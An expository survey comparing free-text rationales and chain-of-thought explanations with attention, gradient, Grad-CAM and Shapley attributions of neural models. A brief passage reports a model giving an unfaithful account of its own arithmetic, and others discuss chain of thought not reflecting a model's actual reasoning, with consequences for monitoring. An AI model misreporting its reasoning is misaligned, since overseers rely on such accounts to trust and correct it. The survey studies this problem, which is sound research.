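# Free-text rationales versus attention and gradient explanations of neural models

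## Two ways to explain a model's decision

Explainable AI is the study of how to show people why a neural network gave a particular output. A network computes its output through a very large number of numerical operations, which nobody can read directly as reasons. Two kinds of explanation are widely used. A free-text rationale explains a decision in ordinary sentences, which may mention things that are not in the input. A feature attribution scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a sentence) by how much it contributed to the output.

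A scene from the Visual Commonsense Reasoning dataset (VCR) shows the difference. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, which has about 290,000 multiple-choice questions on about 110,000 movie scenes. Researchers still use it, and *MMCOMET* (2026) ran recent vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL on it. In the scene, a waitress is bringing food to people at a restaurant table, and one man points at another while looking at her. The model is asked why he is pointing and must choose from four answers. The correct answer is that he is telling the waitress that the other man ordered the pancakes. A model that gets this right must then choose from four rationales. The correct rationale is that she is delivering food and might not know whose order is whose.

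Suppose the explanation is instead a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over an image. A good map would probably highlight the pointing hand, the man it points to, the waitress and the plate. These are all relevant, but the same highlights would also fit some of the wrong answers, such as that the man pointing is giving directions or feels accusatory towards the other. The sentence about the orders is more informative because it covers what the waitress may not know and why someone would want to help her.

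The sentence also has a weakness, because a crowd worker wrote it to justify the correct answer, and it would fit just as well if a model had picked that answer for an unrelated reason. Zellers and colleagues gave the language model BERT each question, the correct answer and four rationales, but no images. It still chose the correct rationale 64.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 93% for people.

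### Scores, attention weights and highlights

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) opens with a survey of several ways to compute a feature attribution. One family of methods deletes or masks a word and measures how much the output changes. Another uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a very small change at each point of the input. A third reads attention weights, the numbers inside the model that set how much it draws on one position when computing the representation of another. For the question about the restaurant, such a weight might set how much the representation of the word "pointing" draws on the part of the image that shows the waitress.

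A large attention weight on a word is likely a poor measure of that word's importance, though many people have used it as one. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, points out that the representation at each position usually contains information from other positions by the time attention applies, so the weight may have little to do with the word itself.

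A highlight is a part of the input selected as the explanation, without scores, and falls between attributions and rationales. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) give an example in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of explanation datasets. The task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other. In one, a race dog with the number eight runs on the track, and in the other, a race dog runs around his yard. The sentences do contradict each other. A highlight might mark "track" and "yard", but the reader would have to work out why those words matter. The free-text explanation gives the reason, which is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Neither sentence contains that information.

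Much of the literature calls highlights "extractive rationales", but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to this term in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They argue that "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the selection, which the model may not have.

### Text before the answer and text after it

Free-text rationales also differ in when the model writes them. A model writes a post-hoc rationale after giving its answer, whereas a chain of thought is reasoning text it writes beforehand. A language model produces text piece by piece, computing each new piece from everything that precedes it, so a chain of thought is part of the input for the answer and can influence it. A post-hoc rationale cannot have influenced the answer, though it may still correctly describe what did.

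A justification written after an answer can be hard to tell apart from reasoning written before it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) collected both from the same three models, instructing them in one case to answer and then justify the answer, and in the other to reason step by step and then answer. For the restaurant scene, either instruction could produce a remark about a waitress who does not know whose order is whose. The remark could have helped the model choose its answer only in the step-by-step version, because there it came before the answer.

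Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's final answer can be predicted from its internal state before it writes any reasoning. They used five fairly small models and four tasks with two possible answers each, and recorded activations at the last position before the chain of thought. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer and position. They built a simple classifier to predict the final answer from these activations, and scored it by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two answers. The classifier scored at least 0.988 for every model on spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

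Logical deduction was also where reasoning text helped most. One model, Gemma 2 9B, went from 65.4% correct without a chain of thought to 89.6% with one. So the text seems to do real work on some tasks and much less on others. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. However, a misleading chain of thought changed the answer more often, and on anachronisms it did so more than half the time for every model. An answer that is already readable from the activations is apparently not yet fixed. (Cox and colleagues call this pattern "post-hoc reasoning". The text still comes before the answer, so it is not a post-hoc rationale.)

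### What makes an explanation good

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from human explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing in the setup makes them accurate. They worry most about cases like a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

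They therefore argue that researchers should not use human ratings of an explanation's quality to measure its faithfulness. People who could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it is wrong.

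An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by researchers who traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Most readers would accept that explanation because they learned to add that way, but it leaves out the lookup.

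Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but hard to use. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) imagine a student who asks a model for the value of 5 factorial. A faithful explanation would describe how the model got to 120, perhaps by memorization or by a process not found in any textbook, but the student would learn more from seeing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

Sufficiency is a narrower property and easier to test. An explanation is sufficient if what it states is enough to determine the model's output. To test a highlight, a researcher can delete the rest of the text and check whether the model's prediction stays the same. DeYoung and colleagues also test comprehensiveness, by removing the highlight and checking whether the model becomes less confident. A highlight can pass one test and fail the other. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a film review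 that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer will not waste any more words on it. The phrase "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient because it is enough to show that the review is negative, but it is not comprehensive because the remark about wasted words still shows this when the phrase is deleted.

Passing such a test does not guarantee that readers will understand the explanation. In their paper on highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg examine systems in which one component selects words and a second predicts from those words alone, so the selected words are sufficient by design. Yet the first component could signal the answer through, say, the number of commas it selects, while a reader assumes that the prediction depends on what the words mean. The length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation and capital letters predicted the systems' decisions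 somewhat better than the same measures of the full text. The design does not rule out such signals, but this result does not prove that the systems used them.

As Sun notes, a free-text rationale is not part of the input, so researchers cannot delete it and see whether the prediction changes. They have to rely on indirect checks.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), early studies measured it with human volunteers, which is hard to do at scale. Hong and Roth use a second language model as the observer. It sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer another question about the same passage, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy with the explanation. For the restaurant scene, the observer could guess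 what the model would answer if the waitress had already put each plate in front of the right person. A rationale about confused orders should help with that guess if the model's answers follow it.

Researchers disagree about how much simulatability adds. Hong and Roth see it as a common basis for comparing very different explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues leave it out of their discussion in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They focus on whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. A main danger is overreliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong, and a convincing rationale for a wrong answer can make this worse.

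### The two positions

*Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) argues that decisions like the one at the restaurant table have to be explained in words. It argues that many of the reasons people ask for concern intentions, relations between people and background knowledge, which cannot be expressed by scoring pixels or words.

The other position is that a model's written rationale is another output, and need not describe the computation behind its answer. On this view, nobody should accept a rationale as an explanation without separate evidence, whereas attention weights and gradients are at least based on quantities inside the model.

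The dispute has practical consequences. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and used the language model GPT-4o to classify their claims. By that classification, 217 of the papers had a method or a safety argument that depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning.

Still, the positions are not complete opposites. Marasović and colleagues present free-text rationales as a complement to attributions. Barez and colleagues do not ask a chain of thought to mention every operation, only the causally important ones, and they want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. Herrewijnen and colleagues expect models' explanations of themselves to be useful even though their faithfulness is in doubt, but add that an unfaithful explanation is not safe to act on. The disagreement comes down to three questions:

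1. What can each form express? A heatmap can show where the waitress is. It is much less clear how it could show that she does not know who ordered the pancakes.
2. Does the explanation reflect the model's computation? This applies to scores as much as to sentences, since a method can compute a score from a model's internals and still misidentify what mattered.
3. What does the explanation do for the person who reads it? It might help that person to predict the model, or to decide when to trust it. Neither benefit is proof of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the more sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, although the scores had nothing to do with how the model worked.

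## The case for free text

The case for free text starts from the fact that a feature attribution can only score things that are in the input. Marasović and colleagues make this case most directly. They argue that when a question calls for common sense, a viewer has to infer the relevant information from the input, so highlighting parts of the input is the wrong kind of explanation. If a picture shows a waitress who is unsure who ordered what, for instance, her uncertainty has no location in the picture. Even a heatmap that scored every pixel by exactly how much it influenced the model would leave it out.

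This claim applies to future heatmaps as well as today's. Better methods would produce more accurate scores, but they would still be scores for pixels.

### Three levels of understanding

Marasović and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a viewer has to understand the scene. The basic content is a waitress, pancakes, and people at a table. The semantic level adds the relations between them, such as the waitress delivering food and one man pointing to another. The pragmatic level adds intentions, such as the pointing man wanting to tell the waitress who ordered the pancakes.

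Heatmaps work well for objects because an object takes up a region of the image. Relations are harder to show, since a reader who sees two men highlighted cannot tell whether one is pointing at the other, or which one is pointing. An intention takes up no region, although a map can highlight evidence of it, such as a pointing hand.

Researchers who work on the pixel side have run into the same limits. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, built a benchmark that pairs about 3,000 visual concepts with the regions of 1,000 images that count as evidence for them. They filtered out words like "happy" and "important" as non-visual, and for some relations they had to construct a region from the boxes around the two objects involved. (A smile is visible, of course, but it is evidence of happiness and not the same thing.)

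Questions that reach the upper levels are common in VCR. A keyword count in *From Recognition to Cognition* found that 38% are why or how questions, 13% concern what happens before or after the moment shown, and 8% concern what someone thinks or feels. The restaurant question also requires an inference about time, because the customers must have ordered earlier, which a still image cannot show.

### What else a sentence can express

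Intentions are the main example of reasons that are hard to attach to a part of the input, but there are at least four other kinds. One is background knowledge. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) describe a question about a photograph of a cake with the number 30 on it. A heatmap could mark the number. But to work out that this is a thirtieth birthday, the viewer also has to know that a number on a cake usually gives someone's age, which the photograph doesn't show.

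Free text can also describe what is absent from an image. In an example from *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a model was asked whether a scene was cloudy. It answered no, with the explanation that the sky was clear blue and there were no clouds. Its attention map highlighted some patches of sky. As Park and colleagues point out, a few clear patches do not rule out clouds elsewhere, and it is unclear whether highlighting the whole sky would be any better.

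The same problem arises with text. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, give an example in which one sentence describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing and a second calls them a young mother and her daughter. The second sentence does not follow from the first, because the woman and child need not be mother and daughter. A highlight could mark "mother" and "daughter", but the reader would still have to notice that nothing in the first sentence shows the two are related.

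Some explanations compare the input with something absent from it. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) trained a model to explain why a bird belongs to a particular species. One of its examples explains that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye. The red eye distinguishes the grebe from the Laysan albatross. A heatmap could mark the eye, but it could not show this comparison because the picture contains no albatross.

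Free text can also express reasons that depend on conditions, using words like "if" and "unless", which a heatmap cannot do. One VCR question is why a woman with a dog cannot go into a house with two other people. One of the candidate rationales is that the dog would probably knock over a potted plant and scratch the couch if it went in, though none of this has happened. A rationale for the restaurant scene could similarly be that the man would not bother to point unless he thought the plates might go to the wrong people.

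But an attention map is sometimes more useful than words. Park and colleagues also show an image of a surfer and ask whether he is leaning forward. The model wrote that he is riding a wave, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. The attention map conveyed his posture at a glance.

Because free text can go beyond the input, it can also include invented details. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) asked people to explain unlikely outcomes of ordinary scenes. One photograph shows a blue backpack on a bench, and the outcome is that the police arrest someone. An annotator explained that a stranger had put drugs in the bag while its owner was in the restroom. No heatmap could express this, but nothing in the photograph supports it. Such invention is fine when the task is to make up a story, but it would be a serious fault in an explanation of why a model made a decision.

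### Earlier collections of written reasons

Marasović and colleagues could build on several years of work that trained models to imitate reasons people had written. Hendricks and colleagues used a dataset of 200 bird species with five descriptive sentences per image. These sentences weren't written as explanations, so the researchers rewarded their generator for sentences that helped a second model guess the species. Park and colleagues paid annotators to write explanations. For photographs of activities, the annotators completed a sentence about how they could tell what the person was doing.

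Training on purpose-written text produced better explanations. On questions about images, human judges rated 45.1% of the explanations from Park's model as at least as good as a human one. For the same model trained on descriptions, the figure was 34.5%.

The e-SNLI dataset is much larger. Camburu and colleagues added explanations to an existing set of 570,000 sentence pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators first highlighted the words they considered essential and then wrote an explanation using them. The researchers also checked that each explanation contained words the annotator had not highlighted, because they believed a correct explanation has to link the key words together and that highlights alone were therefore incomplete.

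Camburu and colleagues also found that explanations are harder to guess than labels. They trained a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and it still got 66 of 100 labels right. Certain words give the label away, such as "nobody", which appears mostly in contradictions. A similar model that had to write an explanation from the second sentence alone got only about 7 of 100 right. This supports free text independently of any comparison with heatmaps, because a correct explanation is better evidence than a correct label that a model has taken both sentences into account.

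*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) contains the most direct comparison of highlights with free text. Its dataset, CoS-E, covers about 8,500 multiple-choice questions, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. For each question, an annotator highlighted words in it and wrote a sentence, in this case that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The researchers gave BERT either the highlights or the sentence as a hint. With only the hint and the answer choices, BERT got 53.0% right from highlights and 84.5% from sentences. When it also had the question, it got 70.0% right with highlights and 89.8% with sentences, compared with 63.8% without a hint.

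Rajani and colleagues conclude that the sentences supply information that is not in the question. That is probably right, but the size of the gap is misleading. The annotators knew the correct answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair and present the result as an upper bound. When they used only explanations that shared no word with any answer choice, accuracy was 67.6%, less than four points above BERT with no hint and slightly below BERT with highlights. Only 23% of the explanations passed this filter, so this is not a direct comparison. Still, much of the advantage of free text in this test seems to come from explanations that reveal the answer.

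### The 2020 experiment

Marasović and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could write rationales for images, and which kinds of visual information would help. They used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards and could not take images as input. Three other models supplied the visual information, one for each level of understanding:

- An object detector listed labels such as "cup" or "chair".
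- A situation recognizer produced a frame, which names the main activity and who or what plays each role in it. For a restaurant scene this might be dining, with people as the agent and a restaurant as the place.
- VisualCOMET, a model for commonsense inference, guessed what had happened before, what would happen next and what people intended.

The researchers tested each kind of information separately, giving it to GPT-2 either as text or as numerical vectors from inside the vision models. They compared all six variants with a GPT-2 that received only the question and the answer.

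They trained and tested on three datasets. VCR has rationales that people wrote for the specific question and image. E-SNLI-VE replaces the first sentence of each e-SNLI pair with the photograph it described, but keeps the old explanation. VQA-E has simpler questions about photographs, and an automatic procedure produced its rationales from captions. For the evaluation, they sampled 244 questions from VCR and 250 examples from each of the other datasets. Three crowdworkers judged each rationale, first without the image and then with it.

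| Information given to GPT-2 (VCR) | Supports the answer, image shown (%) | Supports the answer, image hidden (%) | Mentions nothing unrelated to the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 53.14 | 70.63 | 61.07 |
| Object labels, as text | 54.92 | 75.14 | 60.25 |
| Situation frames, as text | 56.97 | 74.18 | 62.43 |
| Commonsense inferences, as text | 60.93 | 73.91 | 70.22 |
| Objects, as vectors | 47.40 | 69.26 | 54.37 |
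| Situation roles, as vectors | 47.95 | 69.81 | 54.92 |
| Commonsense inferences, as vectors | 59.84 | 81.15 | 72.81 |
| Human-written rationales | 87.16 | 90.71 | 91.67 |

On VCR, 53.14% of the model's rationales supported the answer when it had only text, and 60.93% did with the best visual input. For human rationales the figure was 87.16%. Among the variants that received visual information as text, the gains followed the order of the three levels, with object labels adding about two points, situation frames about four and commonsense inferences about eight. This is consistent with VCR rationales depending mostly on intentions, but the evidence is fairly weak. The smaller gaps could be chance in a sample of 244. Objects and situation roles supplied as vectors gave worse results than no visual information. VisualCOMET was also trained on film stills from the same sources as VCR, which may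 account for some of its lead.

The other datasets needed less inference about people. On VQA-E, situation roles worked best and raised the score from 47.20% to 63.33%, close to the 66.53% for the dataset's own rationales, which are not very good. On contradictions in E-SNLI-VE, objects worked best and raised the score from 46.85% to 60.96%. But when the sentence followed from the image, every kind of visual information made the rationales worse. Marasović and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, whose explanations often rely on details from the caption that the photograph replaced. In one example, the explanation for why a dog is playing is that it is jumping, a detail from a caption the model never sees.

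The text-only model had no access to the image, but it had the question and the correct answer, and it had learned much from web pages about what people usually do and why. This helps explain its score of 70.63% when the image was hidden from the judges. If the answer is that a man is telling a waitress who ordered the pancakes, for example, the model could write that she is holding two plates and looking from one customer to the other. A judge who cannot see the scene has no reason to object, because the rationale only has to fit the answer. When the judges were shown the image, they could see which details were wrong, and the score dropped by more than 17 points. Human rationales lost less than four points, since the people who wrote them had seen the scene.

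The last column of the table gives what Marasović and colleagues call visual fidelity, meaning fidelity to the image rather than faithfulness to the model. Judges checked each rationale for anything that was neither visible in the image nor likely to be there. The best variant scored 72.81%, up from 61.07% for text only.

A check of individual phrases suggests that the commonsense inferences helped more with what people were doing than with which things were present. Judges accepted about 75% of the nouns in the text-only rationales and 80% of those from the best variant, while the share of accepted verb phrases rose from 61% to 74%. Rationales with higher fidelity also tended to support the answer better, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.78 for the models on VCR. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the same crowdworkers answered both questions about each rationale.

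### What newer models write

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Current vision-language models take images directly and can explain an answer without special training on rationales. Son and colleagues compared explanations by GPT-4o and 26 graduate students for scenes like the one with the backpack. On a 1-to-5 scale of specificity, the model's explanations averaged 3.46 and the students' 2.29. However, GPT-4o also did the rating, which may have biased the ratings toward its own style, and a specific explanation can still be wrong.

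*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines the problem of wrong details in explanations. In its example, a model is shown a photograph of a building with a clock on it and asked what time of day it is. The correct answer is afternoon, but the model answers noon. It explains that there is a clock on the building and that the shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. The shadows don't suggest this, and the explanation never mentions the time on the clock, which is the one detail that would settle the question.

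He and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two smaller models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on questions that need background knowledge. They first scored each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it fit common sense. Explanations of wrong answers sounded nearly as sensible as explanations of correct ones, scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on average. Then they used GPT-4o to list the visual details in each explanation and check them against the image. This separated right from wrong answers somewhat better, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.18. The best single measure was whether the explanation favored the model's answer over the alternatives, with gaps of about 0.25.

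The text-only GPT-2 had a similar weakness in 2020. It could fit a rationale to the answer much more easily than to the image. Newer models can process images, but they may still rely on what is usually true. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of image-text pairs that deliberately violate common expectations, so that guessing from experience does not work. Current models still struggle with it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its stronger successors may well invent fewer details, but the problem evidently persists.

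### Whose reasons are these?

Even a rationale with no wrong details may not explain a model's decision. In the 2020 experiment, Marasović and colleagues gave GPT-2 the correct answer and trained it to justify that answer, so there was no model decision to explain. They acknowledge this, defining their task as producing rationales for a model's behavior as if a human had behaved that way. Their results show that text can express reasons involving intentions and background knowledge, but not that the text explains why any model answered as it did.

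Hendricks and colleagues had distinguished introspection explanations from justification explanations four years earlier. An introspection explanation describes how the model reached its output, for instance that a certain filter in the network had a high activation. A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for instance that the bird has red eyes. They chose to generate justifications because these are more useful to people who do not know how the network works. The argument about reasons outside the input supports justifications, but it applies to introspection only if the model itself used those reasons.

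Human-written training data cannot supply that step. The annotators for e-SNLI and CoS-E saw the correct answer and explained why a person would accept it. The workers who wrote VCR's rationales had also written the questions and answers, and they could read captions from the film clip, so some of their reasons may rest on information that is not in the still image. A model trained on such text learns what a good justification looks like. More recent work has the same limit. In 2026, Liang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL write some of their training rationales and gave it the correct answer each time.

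Marasović and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: having the model write the rationale first and base its answer on it. Camburu and colleagues had already tried this with e-SNLI, using one network to write an explanation and a second to choose the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.6%, but the share of correct explanations rose from about 35% to 50%, and to 64% with an attention mechanism. In this setup the label depends on the text, but why the first network wrote that text remains unexplained. Some explanations also fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" could explain why a sentence about a woman in the park entails one about a person in the park, or why it contradicts "There is no person in the park."

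A more basic difficulty is that a model may reach an answer without using any of the reasons people would give for it. Without seeing the images, BERT often picked the right VCR rationale and also chose the correct answer to 53.9% of the questions. Perhaps it had learned that a question about pointing often goes with an answer about telling someone something. If a model chose the answer about the pancakes for that reason, a rationale about what the waitress knows would be a false account of the model's choice, however well it explained the scene. The real reason would be the words "pointing" and "telling", which a feature attribution could in principle find because they are in the input.

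## How attention and gradient explanations work and what they can express

The strongest argument for feature attributions is that they can reveal reasons nobody has thought of, such as a link between the words "pointing" and "telling". A fixed procedure computes the scores from the model's own numbers, and that procedure is not trained to produce explanations people like. If the two words strongly affect the output, a working method will give them high scores, however odd the link seems.

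A fixed procedure can still measure the wrong thing, and a researcher has to choose which procedure to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main methods and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions, such as what counts as the absence of a feature. A researcher could also try several methods and publish the map that looks most sensible. But once the researcher has chosen a method and its settings, the reader's expectations don't affect the result.

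### Evidence nobody expected

Attributions sometimes reveal things that nobody was looking for. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) examined a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most of the high scores went to sensible phrases like "how many", but the model also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, as in one asking whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish. A written justification would almost certainly have mentioned "did" instead.

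They also applied their method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbors, which made no chemical sense. The cause was a flaw in the network's design that made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Heatmaps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

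Saliency maps can sometimes teach people to see evidence they had missed. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* describes two pacemaker models that most cardiologists have trouble telling apart on an X-ray. A network could tell them apart, and a saliency map highlighted the feature that distinguished them. People found the distinction easy once this feature was pointed out. Human-written explanations could not have included the feature if their writers had not noticed it.

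These cases show that attributions can reveal evidence people would not have thought to mention. Researchers picked them because they are striking, so we can't tell from them how often a map is misleading.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are the simplest of these scores to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, each position has three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To update the representation of the word "pointing", the model compares that word's query q with the key kⱼ of every position j it can draw on. It multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the list's length d:

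sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Finally, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ. For example, if the scores for the man's hand, the waitress and a plate were 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

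This calculation limits what attention weights can express. They are never negative, so they cannot show that something counted against an answer. A large weight on a value close to zero adds almost nothing. The weights also describe how the model updates one representation, not how it chose one answer over another. A large model computes a separate set of weights in each of many layers, usually several sets per layer, so someone has to decide which to show or how to combine them.

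Information can also bypass attention. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in older networks that read a text word by word, a word can influence the output through the network's memory. In a transformer, each position similarly passes its own representation forward along with whatever attention adds.

### The plain gradient and integrated gradients

Gradient methods start from a particular output, so their scores do belong to a specific answer. Let f(x) be the model's score for that answer, where x is the input written as numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. The plain gradient for input i is

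gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient of the score with respect to an input xᵢ is the rate at which the score would change if xᵢ changed very slightly and everything else stayed the same. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input at once, so this takes very little computation.

However, the effect of a tiny change to an input can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, x, whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and a gradient explanation would assign the input no importance, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

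Their method, integrated gradients, deals with this by looking at more than one point:

1. Choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. For an image this is often a black picture, and for text it is often a list of zeros in place of each word.
2. Move from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, changing all the inputs together.
3. Compute the gradient at many points along the way and take the average.
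4. Multiply the average for each input by how far that input moved.

As a formula, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, this is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, averaging the gradient over 20 to 300 points along the path is usually enough to get within 5% of this total.

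Because of completeness, the scores can be read as amounts. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. The scores also have signs. For a network that grades eye disease, the edges of lesions in a retinal photograph had positive scores and their interiors had negative scores. A sentence could describe this pattern in general terms, but the exact places and amounts would be hard to put into words.

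Integrated gradients always assign the same scores to two networks that give the same output for every input, even if the networks work differently inside. So irrelevant details of how a network is built cannot distort the scores, but the scores also cannot show which internal steps the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the network's logic or the interactions between inputs.

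### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, designed for convolutional networks, works on internal features instead of pixels. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where its pattern appears. Selvaraju and colleagues use the maps from the last convolutional layer because these should respond to meaningful things like parts of objects while preserving their locations.

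Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of map k at grid position (i, j), and let y be the score for the class of interest, such as "cat". Grad-CAM first computes how strongly y responds to each activation and averages this over the Z positions in the grid:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

A map gets a large weight wₖ if stronger activations in it would raise the score for "cat". Grad-CAM then adds up the maps according to these weights and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

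L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 squares for the networks in the paper, enlarged to cover the image. It can show that the network used the region with the cat, but not that it used the stripes to identify a tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiply the heatmap by a finer map computed from pixel gradients. The ReLU step removes evidence against the class, but reversing the sign of the gradients produces a separate map of that evidence.

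### Shapley values

Researchers usually compare these methods with Shapley values, which need neither gradients nor attention weights. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the d inputs, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in the set S are present and the others take their baseline values.

Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one changes the output when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

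φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that does not include input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The fraction is the probability that exactly those inputs arrive before i. Shapley values are complete too, so they add up to the total change in output.

The main drawback is that an exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ᵈ sets, which is about a million for 20 inputs and far too many to compute for an image with 10,000 pixels. Researchers usually sample random orders instead. Some of the resulting mixtures of real and missing inputs are also unlike anything in the training data, so the model's outputs for them may be odd.

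Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit because raising either one alone from zero leaves the output at zero. Both answers are reasonable, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective.

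### Both needed, or either enough

Suppose two inputs, x and y, are each 1 if a piece of evidence is present and 0 if it is absent. In the restaurant scene, they could stand for the pointing hand and the plates. One model chooses the answer about the pancakes only if both are present, which is the AND rule f = xy. Another chooses it if at least one is present, which is the OR rule f = x + y − xy. The picture contains both the hand and the plates, so each model outputs 1. The baseline is (0, 0).

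| | AND: f = xy | OR: f = x + y − xy |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only one input | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Interaction score | +1 | −1 |

For integrated gradients, the straight line runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Along this line, the gradient for x is y = α under AND and 1 − y = 1 − α under OR, and both average ½. For Shapley values, the two inputs can be added in only two orders. Under AND, the first input adds 0 and the second adds 1, while under OR the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each input comes first in one order and second in the other, so it averages ½ under both rules.

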